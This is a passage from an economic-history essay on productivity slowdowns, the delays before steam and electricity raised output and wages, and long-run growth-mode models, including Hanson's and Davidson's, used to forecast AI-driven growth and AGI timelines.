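Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers tried to measure the benefits of digital services by asking people how much money they would accept to give one up. In one experiment, some participants had to actually stop using Facebook for payment, and the typical user wanted about $48 a month. In a separate study with Erwin Diewert and Kevin Fox, they calculated that including Facebook's benefits would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth.

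That is a lot for one website, but growth in output per hour slowed by 1.5 percentage points, so it would take at least 14 services as valuable as Facebook to offset the slowdown. People report much larger values for some other services, typically about $17,500 a year for search engines. But those answers were hypothetical, and people would presumably demand a huge sum to give up tap water or electric light, whose benefits GDP also largely omitted when they were new.

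Syverson objects that the gap is too large for uncounted digital benefits to explain. He calculated that American GDP in 2015 would have been about 3 trillion dollars higher if productivity had kept growing at its 1995–2004 rate. The largest existing estimate of the internet's uncounted benefits was only about a third of that, and most were far smaller. Productivity growth also slowed in dozens of other countries. The slowdown was no larger in those that used digital technology most, although we would expect it to be if free digital goods were hiding the growth.

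David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf agreed in 2016 that official statistics understate improvements in computers and other equipment. But they pointed out that the same problem existed between 1995 and 2004, when the United States made more of this equipment at home. Correcting the figures therefore raises estimated growth more in those boom years than in later ones, which makes the slowdown slightly larger. They also argued that free services mostly improve people's leisure time, and so belong in a measure of well-being rather than one of market output.

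Brynjolfsson and his colleagues are surely right that people gain a great deal that GDP leaves out. But Syverson and Byrne have the better case on the slowdown, because the error in measured growth depends on how much that omission grew. For the data to be hiding an acceleration like Britain's, the error would have to be far larger than the one needed to explain away the slowdown.

### Exhausted or delayed?

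The economic historian Robert Gordon thinks computers were a smaller invention than electricity or the car. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that a group of late nineteenth-century inventions changed nearly everything about daily life, including food, housing, transport, health and working conditions. Most of these changes, such as replacing a city's horses with motor vehicles or installing running water, could happen only once. Computers mainly changed entertainment, communication and the handling of information, and by 2004 most offices had already switched from paper to screens and the web.

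Gordon's productivity estimates fit this account. Total factor productivity grew by 1.89 per cent a year from 1920 to 1970, 0.57 per cent from 1970 to 1994, 1.03 per cent from 1994 to 2004, and 0.40 per cent in the following decade. Productivity during the computer boom grew a little over half as fast as it had in the fifty years before 1970. Gordon expected output per person to grow by 0.8 per cent a year from 2015 to 2040, partly because of an ageing population and slower progress in education.

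Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson offer the main opposing explanation, which is that the gains are late rather than exhausted. A firm that buys computers also has to write software, retrain its staff and reorganise its work. National accounts record the cost of these efforts but miss much of what they create, so productivity looks too low while firms are investing and too high once they start to benefit. Steam and electricity had long delays as well. (Syverson is on both sides here only in appearance. He rejects the idea that free consumer goods explain the slowdown, but accepts that the accounts miss some investment by firms.)

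"The Productivity J-Curve" estimated that correcting for investment connected with computers and software would raise the measured level of American productivity in 2017 by 15.9 per cent. Even if all of that difference had built up since Solow's remark in 1987, it would add only about half a percentage point to annual productivity growth, which is too little to make the computer age a new era of growth.

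The delay argument is harder to test as a claim about the future because it has no deadline. It could explain slow growth in 1987 and again in 2015, after a boom that many had taken for the payoff. Gordon's argument explains why the easy gains from computers had run out by 2004, but we can't use it to predict what later machines will do, and his figures end before AI systems could do much office work.

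### Fourth revolutions and fifth surges

Other writers avoid the question of growth by counting technologies. Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, announced a "fourth industrial revolution" in 2016. He associates the first three with steam and railways, with electricity and mass production, and with computers. He dates the fourth from around 2000 and includes in it the mobile internet, cheap sensors and AI. This numbering isn't standard. Godin recounts that in 1969 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, was calling the computer the key to the "second industrial revolution".

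The economist Carlota Perez counts five surges, each beginning with an event that made a new group of technologies look profitable:

- 1771: Arkwright's cotton mill at Cromford
- 1829: the *Rocket* steam locomotive
- 1875: Andrew Carnegie's steelworks near Pittsburgh
- 1908: the Ford Model T
- 1971: Intel's microprocessor

In her account, investors first pour money into the new technology, usually until a crash, and the technology then spreads through the rest of the economy. The gaps between the starting dates range from 33 to 63 years and average 50, so a simple extrapolation would have put the start of the sixth surge around 2021.

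These schemes may be useful for studying how technologies and financial booms develop, but the number of surges or revolutions they count is a poor guide to growth. Four of Perez's surges began after 1820, and American income per person stayed close to the same growth path throughout. A sixth surge or a fifth industrial revolution could also leave income close to that path.

### Two precedents or three

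The shift to an information economy was a transition in employment but not in economic growth. Information work came to employ a larger share of American workers than industry ever had, but income per person never departed from its earlier trend for long, and productivity growth slowed after the early 1970s.

A forecaster who defines transitions by what people do for a living therefore has farming, industry and information as precedents. The information transition is the only one with good yearly data throughout, and growth did not accelerate during it. On this evidence, AI could take over most office work and growth could still stay near 2 per cent a year.

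If a transition is defined by faster growth, there have been only two, the agricultural and the industrial, and Roodman names only these. Those two cases are a reasonable basis for estimating how large another acceleration might be, but they can't show how likely one is, because the definition excludes the shift to an information economy, when growth didn't speed up. Both transitions also began before anyone kept national accounts.

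It may still be too early to classify the information economy. If we date British industry from 1760, lasting acceleration took 62 years to arrive, since Crafts and Mills find it in 1822. The same delay after 1960 would end in 2022. One British case is hardly enough to establish a normal delay, but it makes sixty years of ordinary growth less conclusive as evidence against a transition of the same kind. And since AI runs on computers, if growth accelerates in the 2030s, historians might reasonably describe it as a late result of the information economy rather than the start of a new one.

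## How long did steam and electricity take to raise output and wages?

James Watt patented his steam engine in 1769, but steam raised British productivity most after 1850. New York had an electric power station by 1882, but American factories gained most from electricity in the 1920s. People who expect AI to take decades to change the economy usually have these two delays in mind. They often add a third delay, between output and wages, because British output per worker rose for much of the early nineteenth century while wages barely rose. The three delays had different causes, and faster invention would have shortened some of them much more than others.

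### Why steam power stayed expensive

Newcomen's engine of 1712 burned about 30 pounds of coal to supply one horsepower for an hour. Watt's engine needed 12.5 pounds, but British firms still installed steam engines slowly. The estimates below are from Crafts (2004), *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*. Costs are in the prices of the time and are for a textile mill near Manchester, except the 1760 figure, which is for an engine at a mine.

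| Year | Steam, horsepower | Water, horsepower | Yearly cost of one steam horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | £33.5 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | £20.4 |
| 1830 | 165,000 | 165,000 | £20.4 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | £8.0 |
| 1907 (cost: 1910) | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | £4.0 |

Steam did not supply as much power as water until 1830, about sixty years after Watt's patent. Steam engines then made up about 1.5 per cent of Britain's capital stock. Even in 1870, mines and cotton mills used almost half of all steam power, while farms and most services used hardly any.

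The cost column explains much of this. Steam power cost mill owners as much in 1830 as in 1800, because Watt's engines worked at low pressure and engineers had found no economical way to use high pressure in a mill. High-pressure steam needs less coal but a much better boiler. Early in the nineteenth century, Arthur Woolf built high-pressure engines in Cornwall, where tin mines paid a great deal for coal. Lancashire mills had cheap coal and needed very reliable power, so they had little reason to copy him until a better boiler appeared in the early 1840s. Engineers raised pressures much further after 1850, when advances in the theory of heat explained why this saved fuel. Coal use fell to about 5 pounds per horsepower-hour in the middle of the nineteenth century and 2 pounds by the early twentieth.

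The same problem was worse for ships, which had to carry their coal. A steamship first crossed the Atlantic under continuous steam in 1838, but steamships then burned so much coal that they had little room for cargo. In 1870, they could profitably sail about 3,500 miles. By the 1890s, they could profitably reach the Far East, after engines had improved further and steel had become cheap enough for lighter hulls.

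### Measuring what steam added

Crafts wanted to know how much of the growth in British output per worker came from steam. He counted two effects, the extra steam equipment per worker and the falling cost of the power it supplied:

steam's contribution = (steam's share of national income × growth of steam capital per worker) + (yearly saving from cheaper steam power, as a share of GDP)

For engines in mills and mines between 1870 and 1910, the calculation runs as follows.

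1. Steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 per cent a year, and the owners of engines earned 2.2 per cent of national income. Multiplying the two gives 0.09 percentage points of growth a year.
2. The yearly cost of a horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices, a saving of £3.9.
3. Britain had 9.659 million steam horsepower at the end of the period, so the total saving was about £37.7 million, or 1.84 per cent of GDP.
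4. Spread over forty years, that adds about 0.05 points a year, for a total of 0.14.

The saving in step 3 is probably a little too high, because firms would have bought less power at the old price. Crafts made similar calculations for railways and steamships. The table gives each contribution to yearly growth in output per worker, in percentage points.

| Period | Engines in mills and mines | Railways | Steamships | Total |
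|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

On these figures, steam raised output per worker by about 1 per cent over the seventy years to 1830, and by more than 8 per cent in the twenty years after 1850. Crafts puts the lag after Watt at about 80 years in one place and about 100 in another, which match the start and end of the peak period. Counting from Newcomen makes the lag 140 to 160 years. Well over half of the peak contribution came from railways, an industry that didn't exist in Watt's time.

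The calculation leaves out benefits that engine owners weren't paid for, such as new ways of organising production around steady power. Crafts thinks these were negligible before 1850, because inventors had developed the main textile machines for other forms of power and canals had already allowed Manchester and Birmingham to grow. They may have been larger afterwards. The American Corliss engine, which reached Britain in 1861, ran more smoothly and may have encouraged larger factories. Including these benefits would therefore strengthen the finding that steam mattered most after 1850.

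Robert Fogel, who studied American railways, argued that without steam, investors would have put their money into something else and earned a normal return, so only the cost savings from steam should count. On that view, steam's contribution in 1850–70 falls from 0.41 to 0.21 percentage points a year. It still peaks in that period, so the date of the peak is much more certain than its size.

Steam never added as much to yearly growth as information technology did in the United States between 1974 and 1990. Crafts puts information technology's contribution in that period at 0.68 percentage points a year. Near the end of the period, Solow remarked that the computer age was not showing up in the productivity statistics. Crafts suggests that the real puzzle may be why people expected so much from computers so soon.

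### One big motor, then many small ones

Economists often compare computers with electricity instead, following the economic historian Paul David. David (1990) pointed out that in 1899, electric lighting had reached only 3 per cent of American homes, and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in factories. An observer in 1900 could have made Solow's complaint about dynamos, the machines that generate electricity.

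Steam had shaped factory buildings as well as their machinery. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine that turned long shafts, and belts carried the motion from the shafts to each machine. History News Network explains that owners spread the work over several floors around the engine, and that all the belts ran at the same speed. Managers had to place a machine where a belt could reach it, even if the next step in production happened two floors away.

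At first, owners who bought electric power usually replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts, so the way people worked didn't change. In the 1920s, more factories put a separate motor on each machine, which was called "unit drive". Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put everything on one floor, and stop one machine without affecting the others.

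The horsepower counts in Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment* can be used to trace the early spread of motors. Devine (1983) covers the later years.

| Year | Electric motors' share of power in American factories |
|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% |
| 1899 | 5% |
| 1904 | 12% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1920 | The largest source |
| 1929 | About 78% |

Devine considers this perhaps the fastest and most complete change of its kind, yet it took about 45 years to get from the first electric motor in a factory to the 78 per cent reached in 1929. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes David's explanation that it didn't pay to replace steam- and water-powered factories that still worked.

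Suppose a steam-powered factory costs $10,000 a year to run and an electric one costs $8,000. Building either one costs $30,000, borrowed at 10 per cent interest. A firm without a factory should choose electricity, because it saves $2,000 a year. A firm that already has a steam-powered factory should keep it, because a new building would cost $3,000 a year in interest to save $2,000. The better technology then spreads mainly as firms expand or as old buildings wear out. Allen estimates that capital in nineteenth-century Britain wore out at 2.4 per cent a year, which would leave half of the old stock in use after 29 years.

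Even expanding firms did not always choose electricity. By Atack and Bateman's count, total power in American factories rose by 8.3 million horsepower between 1899 and 1909, while electric motor capacity rose by only 4.1 million. The wait for old buildings to wear out therefore can't explain the whole delay. Motors and power stations were still improving, and in 1909 factories generated their own electricity for nearly two-thirds of their motor capacity.

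The gains in productivity came in the 1920s. Productivity in American manufacturing grew about 5 percentage points a year faster in 1919–29 than in the previous decade, and David found that roughly half of the acceleration was statistically associated with the growth in electric motors. Managers were also introducing assembly lines and other new methods at the time, so it's hard to separate the effect of the motors from the effect of everything factories did with them, which is partly David's point. Crafts puts the lag between the first commercial power stations and the productivity gains at about 40 years, roughly half the lag for steam.

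### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can make productivity look worse before improving it. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) attribute this to a gap in national accounts, which include the costs of reorganising but miss much of what it creates. They see the same gap in the computer figures.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit of goods a year. It buys a new kind of machine and assigns 10 workers to reorganise production for five years. Afterwards, all 100 make goods again and produce 120 units a year.

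| | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers making goods | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Workers reorganising | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Goods produced per year | 100 | 90 | 120 |
| Uncounted investment per year | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Measured output per worker | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| Output per worker including the investment | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

Measured output per worker falls by 10 per cent and then rises by 33 per cent, although nobody worked less productively during the five years. A graph of measured productivity over time looks a little like a letter J, with a dip followed by a rise well above the old level.

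The accounts also overstate the productivity gain at the end. Over five years, the firm put 50 units' worth of work into reorganising, which the accounts did not count as capital. If such investments normally earn 10 per cent a year, 5 of the 20 extra units are an ordinary return on that work. Only the other 15 represent higher productivity in the economist's sense.

The correction for computers and software is fairly small when spread over time. The working-paper version of *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) put it at 11.3 per cent of the official productivity level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent at the end of 2017. The official figures therefore understated growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates, which explains only a fraction of the slowdown after 2004. The working paper also found that the effect of AI-related investment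 was small but growing.

Weak productivity growth could mean either that firms are making a large hidden investment or that the technology isn't very useful. Telling these apart requires separate evidence on whether firms are reorganising.

### Engels' pause

Friedrich Engels described the poverty of English workers in an 1845 book. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) named the preceding decades after him because output per worker had risen while real wages had hardly risen. Allen used output estimates by Crafts and Harley and a wage index by Charles Feinstein. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 per cent and the real wage by only 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and the real wage by 123 per cent.

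| Period | Growth of output per worker, per cent a year | Growth of real wages, per cent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| 1800–30 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| 1830–60 | 1.12 | 0.86 |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03 | 1.61 |

A person who started work at 15 in 1800 would have turned 45 before the average wage began to rise. Allen did not adjust for any lengthening of the working year, so some of the extra output may have come from people working more.

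Gregory Clark thinks that wages grew faster than Feinstein estimated and that total output grew more slowly than Crafts and Harley estimated, which would make workers the main winners from industrialisation. The dispute over wages is mostly about prices. Allen accepts that Clark improved some parts of the price index but thinks he made others worse. An index that combines the best parts of Clark's and Feinstein's is much closer to Feinstein's.

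Clark's lower estimate of output growth depends on a high figure for national income in 1801, which he based partly on rents for newly let property. New rents rise ahead of average rents when prices are going up, as they were during the Napoleonic Wars, so his income figure is probably too high. Even Clark's wage series shows a pause in wage growth, though a milder one. The evidence for a period of slow wage growth is therefore stronger than the evidence for any exact figure.

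### Why wages stopped rising

Allen's explanation is that new technology made capital scarce. Workers who could produce more needed more machines and workshops, and growing industrial towns needed more housing. Firms couldn't easily use less equipment per worker. In Allen's model, if labour became 10 per cent cheaper relative to capital, firms would reduce capital per worker by only about 2 per cent. Owners of capital could therefore earn more, and the profit rate rose from about 10 per cent in the late eighteenth century to over 20 per cent by the middle of the nineteenth.

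Higher profits eventually ended the shortage of capital. Workers saved almost nothing, while capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits, so investment grew as income shifted towards capitalists. Investment rose from about 6 per cent of national income in 1760 to 11 per cent in the 1830s. Once there was enough capital for the new methods, wages grew along with productivity.

The model reproduces the timing of the pause well, but Allen chose its constants to match the shares of income going to labour, capital and land in 1770 and 1860. The shift towards profits is therefore partly a result of that choice, and the timing between those years and the rise in wages afterwards are better tests of the model. Allen also calculated profits by subtracting wages and rents from GDP. If Feinstein's wage estimates are too low, Allen's profit estimates are too high, so capital's rising share isn't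 independent evidence that wages stagnated.

Rapid population growth, which Thomas Malthus would have blamed for the pause in wage growth, seems to have been necessary for it but not sufficient. When Allen ran the model without population growth, the gap between wages and output almost disappeared, because the country no longer had to equip so many new workers. But population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages rose strongly.

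War and trade policy may also have contributed. The Napoleonic Wars and bad harvests made food expensive, and the Corn Laws kept grain prices high until 1846. Allen's model follows the wage data without including any of these events, which suggests they weren't essential. They may still have had some effect, particularly since Britain was at war for about half of the thirty years in which wages didn't grow.

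Average wages also don't show how much some workers lost. According to Kishtainy's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025), mechanical looms ruined the hand-loom weavers of Manchester, many of whom survived on collapsing wages by working 18 hours a day. He explains this using the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's distinction between two effects of technology. Machines displace people from some tasks, but technology can also create new tasks that people do better than machines, such as the work of engineers and telephone operators. The second effect became stronger in the later nineteenth century. Allen's model has only one kind of worker, so it can't represent a weaver whose skill has lost its value.

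Acemoglu and Simon Johnson use the same history to argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that higher productivity doesn't automatically raise wages. In their account, workers gained later in the century because railways and other new industries created new kinds of jobs, and because unions and wider voting rights gave workers more power to demand a share. They worry that firms will use AI mainly to replace people, and that wages could again fall behind.

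Their point about new jobs fits the dates better than their point about political power. Average wages began to rise in the 1830s and 1840s, as Britain was building its railways. But most urban working men got the vote only in 1867, and unions gained secure legal status in 1871. Political power may help explain why wages grew faster than output after 1860, but it came too late to have started the rise in wages.

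Steam probably didn't cause the pause in wage growth. It added only 0.02 percentage points a year to growth in 1800–30, when wages stagnated most, and it contributed most after 1850, when they were rising. *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (Crafts, 2021) therefore denies that the Industrial Revolution is a template for a general-purpose technology that badly harms workers' living standards. The University of Sussex's summary of the paper, *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* (2021), attributes the slow wage growth to slow productivity growth, not to machines causing mass unemployment. This is convincing about jobs but less so about pay, because output per worker rose nearly four times as much as wages between 1780 and 1840 on the estimates Allen used.

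### Are the delays getting shorter?

Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied how quickly 15 technologies spread across 166 countries in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010). On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies faster. This is good evidence that technologies now reach more of the world sooner. But Comin and Hobijn measured the time until a country began to use a technology, while the lags for steam and electricity are the time until productivity rose in a leading economy, so a country could adopt computers early and still wait decades for productivity to rise.

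The lags in leading economies also seem to shrink, from at least 80 years for steam to about 40 for electricity. For computers, the lag is only 24 years if we count from the microprocessor in 1971 to the faster productivity growth after 1995. But businesses and government agencies could buy computers from the early 1950s, and counting from then makes the lag about as long as it was for electricity. Three cases are weak evidence for a trend, especially when the lags depend so much on which starting dates we choose.

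Crafts expected AI to raise productivity sooner than steam or electricity did. His reasons were that rich countries now have better science, spend more on research and have more developed capital markets, and that machine-learning systems can improve themselves. He gave no date and was writing before the chatbots of the following years. He also thought AI might matter most as a new "method of invention", a way to make research more productive. He believed a new method of invention was the essence of the Industrial Revolution, which raised the long-run rate of technical progress much more than it raised growth at the time.

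If AI speeds up research, the causes of the earlier delays matter more than their average length. The Sussex summary lists three causes: the technology improves gradually, equipment becomes cheaper gradually, and firms take time to reorganise.

Steam took a long time mostly because the technology was slow to invent. Roughly ninety years separated Watt's patent from the middle of the peak period, and for more than seventy of them Lancashire mills had no boiler that made high pressure worthwhile. Better science could plausibly have shortened that wait by decades. With electricity, invention accounted for less of the delay. Factories had usable motors from the mid-1880s, and although the motors kept improving, the owners' existing buildings and methods held back the gains, so faster research alone would have saved less time.

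The two kinds of delay aren't completely separate, because a large enough improvement can make it worth replacing equipment that still works. In the factory example, the owner keeps the old building if electricity saves $2,000 a year but would replace it immediately if electricity saved $4,000. Faster invention could therefore shorten reorganisation, but building and retraining would still take time. Britain opened its first major railway in 1830, with a working locomotive and eager investors, but didn't complete the main routes until the early 1850s.

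## What do the past transitions suggest about the date and size of the next?

Steam and electricity show how long a single technology can take to yield economic benefits. Some forecasters ask instead when the whole world economy will next move to a faster rate of growth, and how fast it will then grow. They treat the adoption of farming and the Industrial Revolution as separate episodes and look for patterns in the time between them and in how much each one sped up growth. From much the same history, one economist gets an economy that doubles about every two weeks, while another gets growth of 2.8 per cent a year.

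### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson describes history as a sequence of growth modes, long periods in which the world economy grows at a steady exponential rate. According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, he was the first to study output instead of population over a very long span. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised until the end of 2000) starts with De Long's estimates of world output. It replaces the population figures from before 10,000 BC with two newer estimates of about ten thousand people two million years ago and about half a million around 750,000 BC. The resulting dataset has 54 points.

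He first tried adding up several exponential curves. In such a sum, a fast-growing new economy starts out too small to notice inside a slow-growing old one, and eventually outgrows it. The sum needed four curves to fit well, and Hanson could not match one of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, to any familiar kind of economy. It seemed to be there only to smooth the change from farming to industry. He therefore preferred a formula in which the data determine how sudden each change is:

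output = (old^a + new^a)^(1/a)

Economists call this a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) combination. If a = 1, it is a plain sum. The growth rate of the whole economy is always a weighted average of the old rate and the new one, and a determines how early the new rate starts to matter.

- If a = 2.4, the value Hanson found for farming's replacement of hunting, the new growth rate has a weight of about 0.002 per cent.
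- If a = 1, its weight is about 1 per cent.
- If a = 0.094, his value for industry's replacement of farming, its weight is 39 per cent.

In the fitted model, the change to farming is abrupt, while the change to industry takes centuries. Hanson's explanation is that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry, which in turn supplied farmers with better tools.

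With three curves, the average error was 1.7 per cent. The last two columns below convert his results from doublings into multiples.

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode | Growth of output during the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | About 150-fold | About 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | About 250-fold | About 190-fold |
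| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | About 140-fold | Over 590-fold by 2000 |

The date for industry looks strange because it marks the year when the new term overtakes the old one. In this model, the world was still in the middle of the transition to industry when Hanson wrote, so output in his data was doubling about every 15 years instead of every 6.3.

Hanson estimates that if the next speed-up resembles one of the earlier three, the doubling time of output will fall from 6.3 years to 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. He argues that the next mode could plausibly arrive within a century, because output grew a few hundredfold in each earlier mode and has already grown that much under industry. In the abstract of the final version, he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode with a doubling time of days.

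Such a change would give very little warning. In Hanson's worked example, the growth rate first rises noticeably in 2041, when it is 6 per cent above its previous level (for example, 4.24 per cent a year instead of 4). In 2040, the difference is less than 0.4 per cent. By 2047, if the new mode has met no limits, the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did from two million BC to 2040.

### How much can three cases support?

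Three speed-ups are a very small sample, and arguably only two should count, because the other doesn't compare one economy with another. For the speed-up at the start of hunting, Hanson used the growth of the largest animals' brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years. It isn't obvious that brain size is comparable to economic output.

The early data are guesses, but changing them affects the forecasts less than one might expect. Suppose there were 100,000 people two million years ago instead of 10,000. Output would then have doubled only between five and six times during the hunting mode, or about once every 350,000 years. Farming would have sped up growth nearly 400-fold instead of 250-fold, and hunting about 100-fold instead of 150-fold. These are big changes, but they only move one of the forecasts from 1.3 weeks to a little under one week, and another from 2.1 weeks to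 about 3.4. AI Impacts likewise found that its broad conclusions about accelerating growth were not sensitive to the population estimates from before 10,000 BC.

The model's flexibility is a more serious problem. Each of the three curves has a starting size and a growth rate, and each of the two transitions has its own value of a, so Hanson could adjust eight numbers to fit 54 data points that scholars had not estimated independently. In a comment on Garfinkel's *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a researcher with a rival growth model pointed out that modellers usually choose a curve and add an error term without specifying what the errors should look like, and that "every model then fits".

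Hanson's forecast depends heavily on which version of his model is used. The successive speed-ups are similar in size only in the CES version. The sum of four exponentials fits almost as well, but its speed-ups are about 150-fold, 270-fold, 15-fold and 4-fold, so the next doubling time could be anything from about 18 days to four years.

The speed of the industrial mode is also uncertain. *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, a later essay by Hanson, puts industrial growth at 60 times faster than farming based on the observed doubling time of 15 years, and 150 times faster based on the six years it approaches in his model. A second speed-up of the same size would cut the doubling time to three months in the first case and two weeks in the second.

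Even the 15-year doubling time depends on how we count new kinds of goods. In the series Hanson used, world output grew 37-fold in the twentieth century. The Economist's *What if AI made the world's economic growth explode?* (2025) gives an average growth rate of 2.8 per cent a year. At that rate, output would have grown about 16-fold over the century and doubled every 25 years. Most of the gap presumably comes from De Long's extra factor for goods that nobody could buy in 1800.

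Hanson expected readers to find a two-week doubling time too fantastic to take seriously. He replied that a correct forecast would have seemed just as fantastic before each earlier transition. He also argued that his conclusion doesn't depend on such a short doubling time. Even a "slow" new mode that doubled every two years could go through twenty doublings, more than any mode so far, and still be over in forty years.

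Hanson also suggested that a faster mode might not have started earlier because it required an economy of a certain size or density, or a key technology that had previously been too expensive. The new mode should then exist on a small scale before it affects total output, so we can look for activities that already grow at the new rate. The number of scientific journals, for example, has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. Hanson suggested that computer hardware, which was doubling every one to two years, might be a similar sign of the next mode. The idea is useful, but many fast-growing activities never take over the economy, and Hanson acknowledged that such growth almost always slows down.

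Hanson tested the model by refitting it using only data up to 1900. The sum of four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold between 1900 and 2000, very close to the 37-fold growth in his data. The CES version, which he preferred, predicted only 22-fold growth because it put the transition to industry in 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of the industrial doubling time hardly changed, though, so he concluded that his estimates of growth rates were more reliable than his estimates of dates.

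Neither version fits growth since 2000 well. In the CES version the old and new growth rates have equal weight in 2020, which implies growth of nearly 6 per cent a year and rising. The sum of exponentials implies about 4.7 per cent. World output has grown by around 3 per cent a year, or closer to 4 with an allowance like De Long's for new goods. The estimate of 6.3 years for industry's doubling time, from which Hanson calculated the two weeks, therefore looks too short. If the true doubling time is 25 years, industry grew only 36 times as fast as farming, and another speed-up of that size would give a doubling time of about eight months, still far shorter than any in economic history.

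### The choice of clock

Hanson's dates were much less stable than his growth rates. On 1 June 1998, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, he used the supply and demand for investment to estimate that the next transition was about a century and a half away. Four days later, in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he wrote that it might come within about 50 years. In the May 2000 version, he listed the dates that would follow if the current growth mode lasted as long as one of the earlier ones.

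| Version of the model | What stays the same from mode to mode | Possible dates |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of four exponentials | Doublings of world output | 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162 |
| CES combination | Doublings of world output | 1976, 1996 or 2072 |
| CES combination | Doublings of the mode's own term while it is the largest | 2067, 2075 or 2120 |

Three of the ten dates had already passed when he wrote the list. The other seven span 130 years, although he used the same data throughout.

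A simpler method is to treat transitions as random events and estimate how often they occur. This requires a unit in which to count the opportunities for a transition. If we count in years, two transitions in 12,000 years make one per 6,000 years, or a chance of just under 2 per cent per century. If we count in doublings of output, Hanson's figures suggest roughly one transition per eight doublings. If output doubles every twenty years, a century contains five doublings, and the chance of at least one transition is 1 − (7/8)^5, or about 49 per cent.

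| Clock | Chance of a transition in the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 6,000 per year | 2% |
| 1 in 8 per doubling, with output doubling every 70 years | 17% |
| 1 in 8 per doubling, with output doubling every 25 years | 41% |
| 1 in 8 per doubling, with output doubling every 20 years | 49% |
| 1 in 8 per doubling, with output doubling every 15 years | 59% |

Counting in years seems clearly wrong if transitions depend on inventions. It assumes a breakthrough was as likely in a year around 8000 BC, when a few million people lived mostly in isolated groups, as in a year when billions of people share research. In Jones's model, for example, ideas come faster as the population grows.

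Counting in doublings allows for this, but we could equally assume that each unit of output brings the same chance of a breakthrough. At current growth rates, people will produce more in the next thirty years than in all of history so far. If all past output brought two transitions, another within a century would be almost certain. Choosing between three units, none of them absurd, therefore changes the estimate from 2 per cent to nearly 100.

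In the table, each doubling has the same one in eight chance of bringing a transition, however many have gone before. But if a mode runs out after about eight doublings, the next transition is overdue. Hanson counted more than 9.2 doublings under industry by 2000, against 8.9 for hunting and 7.6 for farming. About two of the industrial doublings come from De Long's extra factor of four, which De Long himself called somewhat arbitrary. Without that factor, industry would have had slightly fewer doublings than either earlier mode, and the next transition would not have looked overdue in 2000.

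### Davidson's semi-informative priors

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, proposed a more systematic way to use such base rates to estimate when researchers would build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is roughly a system that can do almost any mental task as well and as cheaply as a person. Davidson set aside how capable AI systems already were and based his estimate only on when the research began, how much effort went into it, and how often comparable projects had succeeded.

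His method extends an old rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If something has failed to happen in n trials, Laplace's rule puts the chance of success in the next trial at 1/(n + 2). Applied to AI, this would have given a 50 per cent chance of AGI in the first year of research, which is far too high. Davidson replaced the 2 with a number chosen from history:

chance of success next year = 1 / (N + n)

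Here 1/N is the chance in the first year, and n is the number of years that have since passed without success. He started counting in 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College established AI as a research field.

He chose the starting chance by looking at several reference classes. One contained technological developments that transformed work and society, most obviously the farming and industrial revolutions. Others included ambitious goals that a serious research field had set itself, which are achieved much more often. He also tried counting trials by the number of researchers or the amount of computing. Because both had grown very quickly, this raised his estimates. His central estimates of the chance were about 8 per cent by 2036 and about 20 per cent by 2100.

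The formula shows how much the reference class matters. For example, the class could be revolutions in work and society, with no success in the 70 years from 1956 to 2025.

- Counting in years, N is 6,000, and the chance of success in the 75 years from 2026 to 2100 is about 1 per cent.
- Counting in doublings of output, with eight doublings of twenty years each, N is 160, and the chance is about 25 per cent.

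Seventy years without success barely change the first figure, because 70 is tiny compared with 6,000. The rule takes a few decades to correct a starting chance that is much too high, but it would need thousands of years to correct one that is too low by the same factor. The answer therefore again depends mostly on the clock.

Davidson's approach is more useful as a check on other forecasts than as a forecast. Someone who gives AGI a one in a million chance this century needs to explain why AI is so much less promising than other things people have tried to invent. But because the method leaves out everything people have learned from building AI systems, forecasters should give its figures less weight as that evidence accumulates.

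### Is a tenfold speed-up a precedent?

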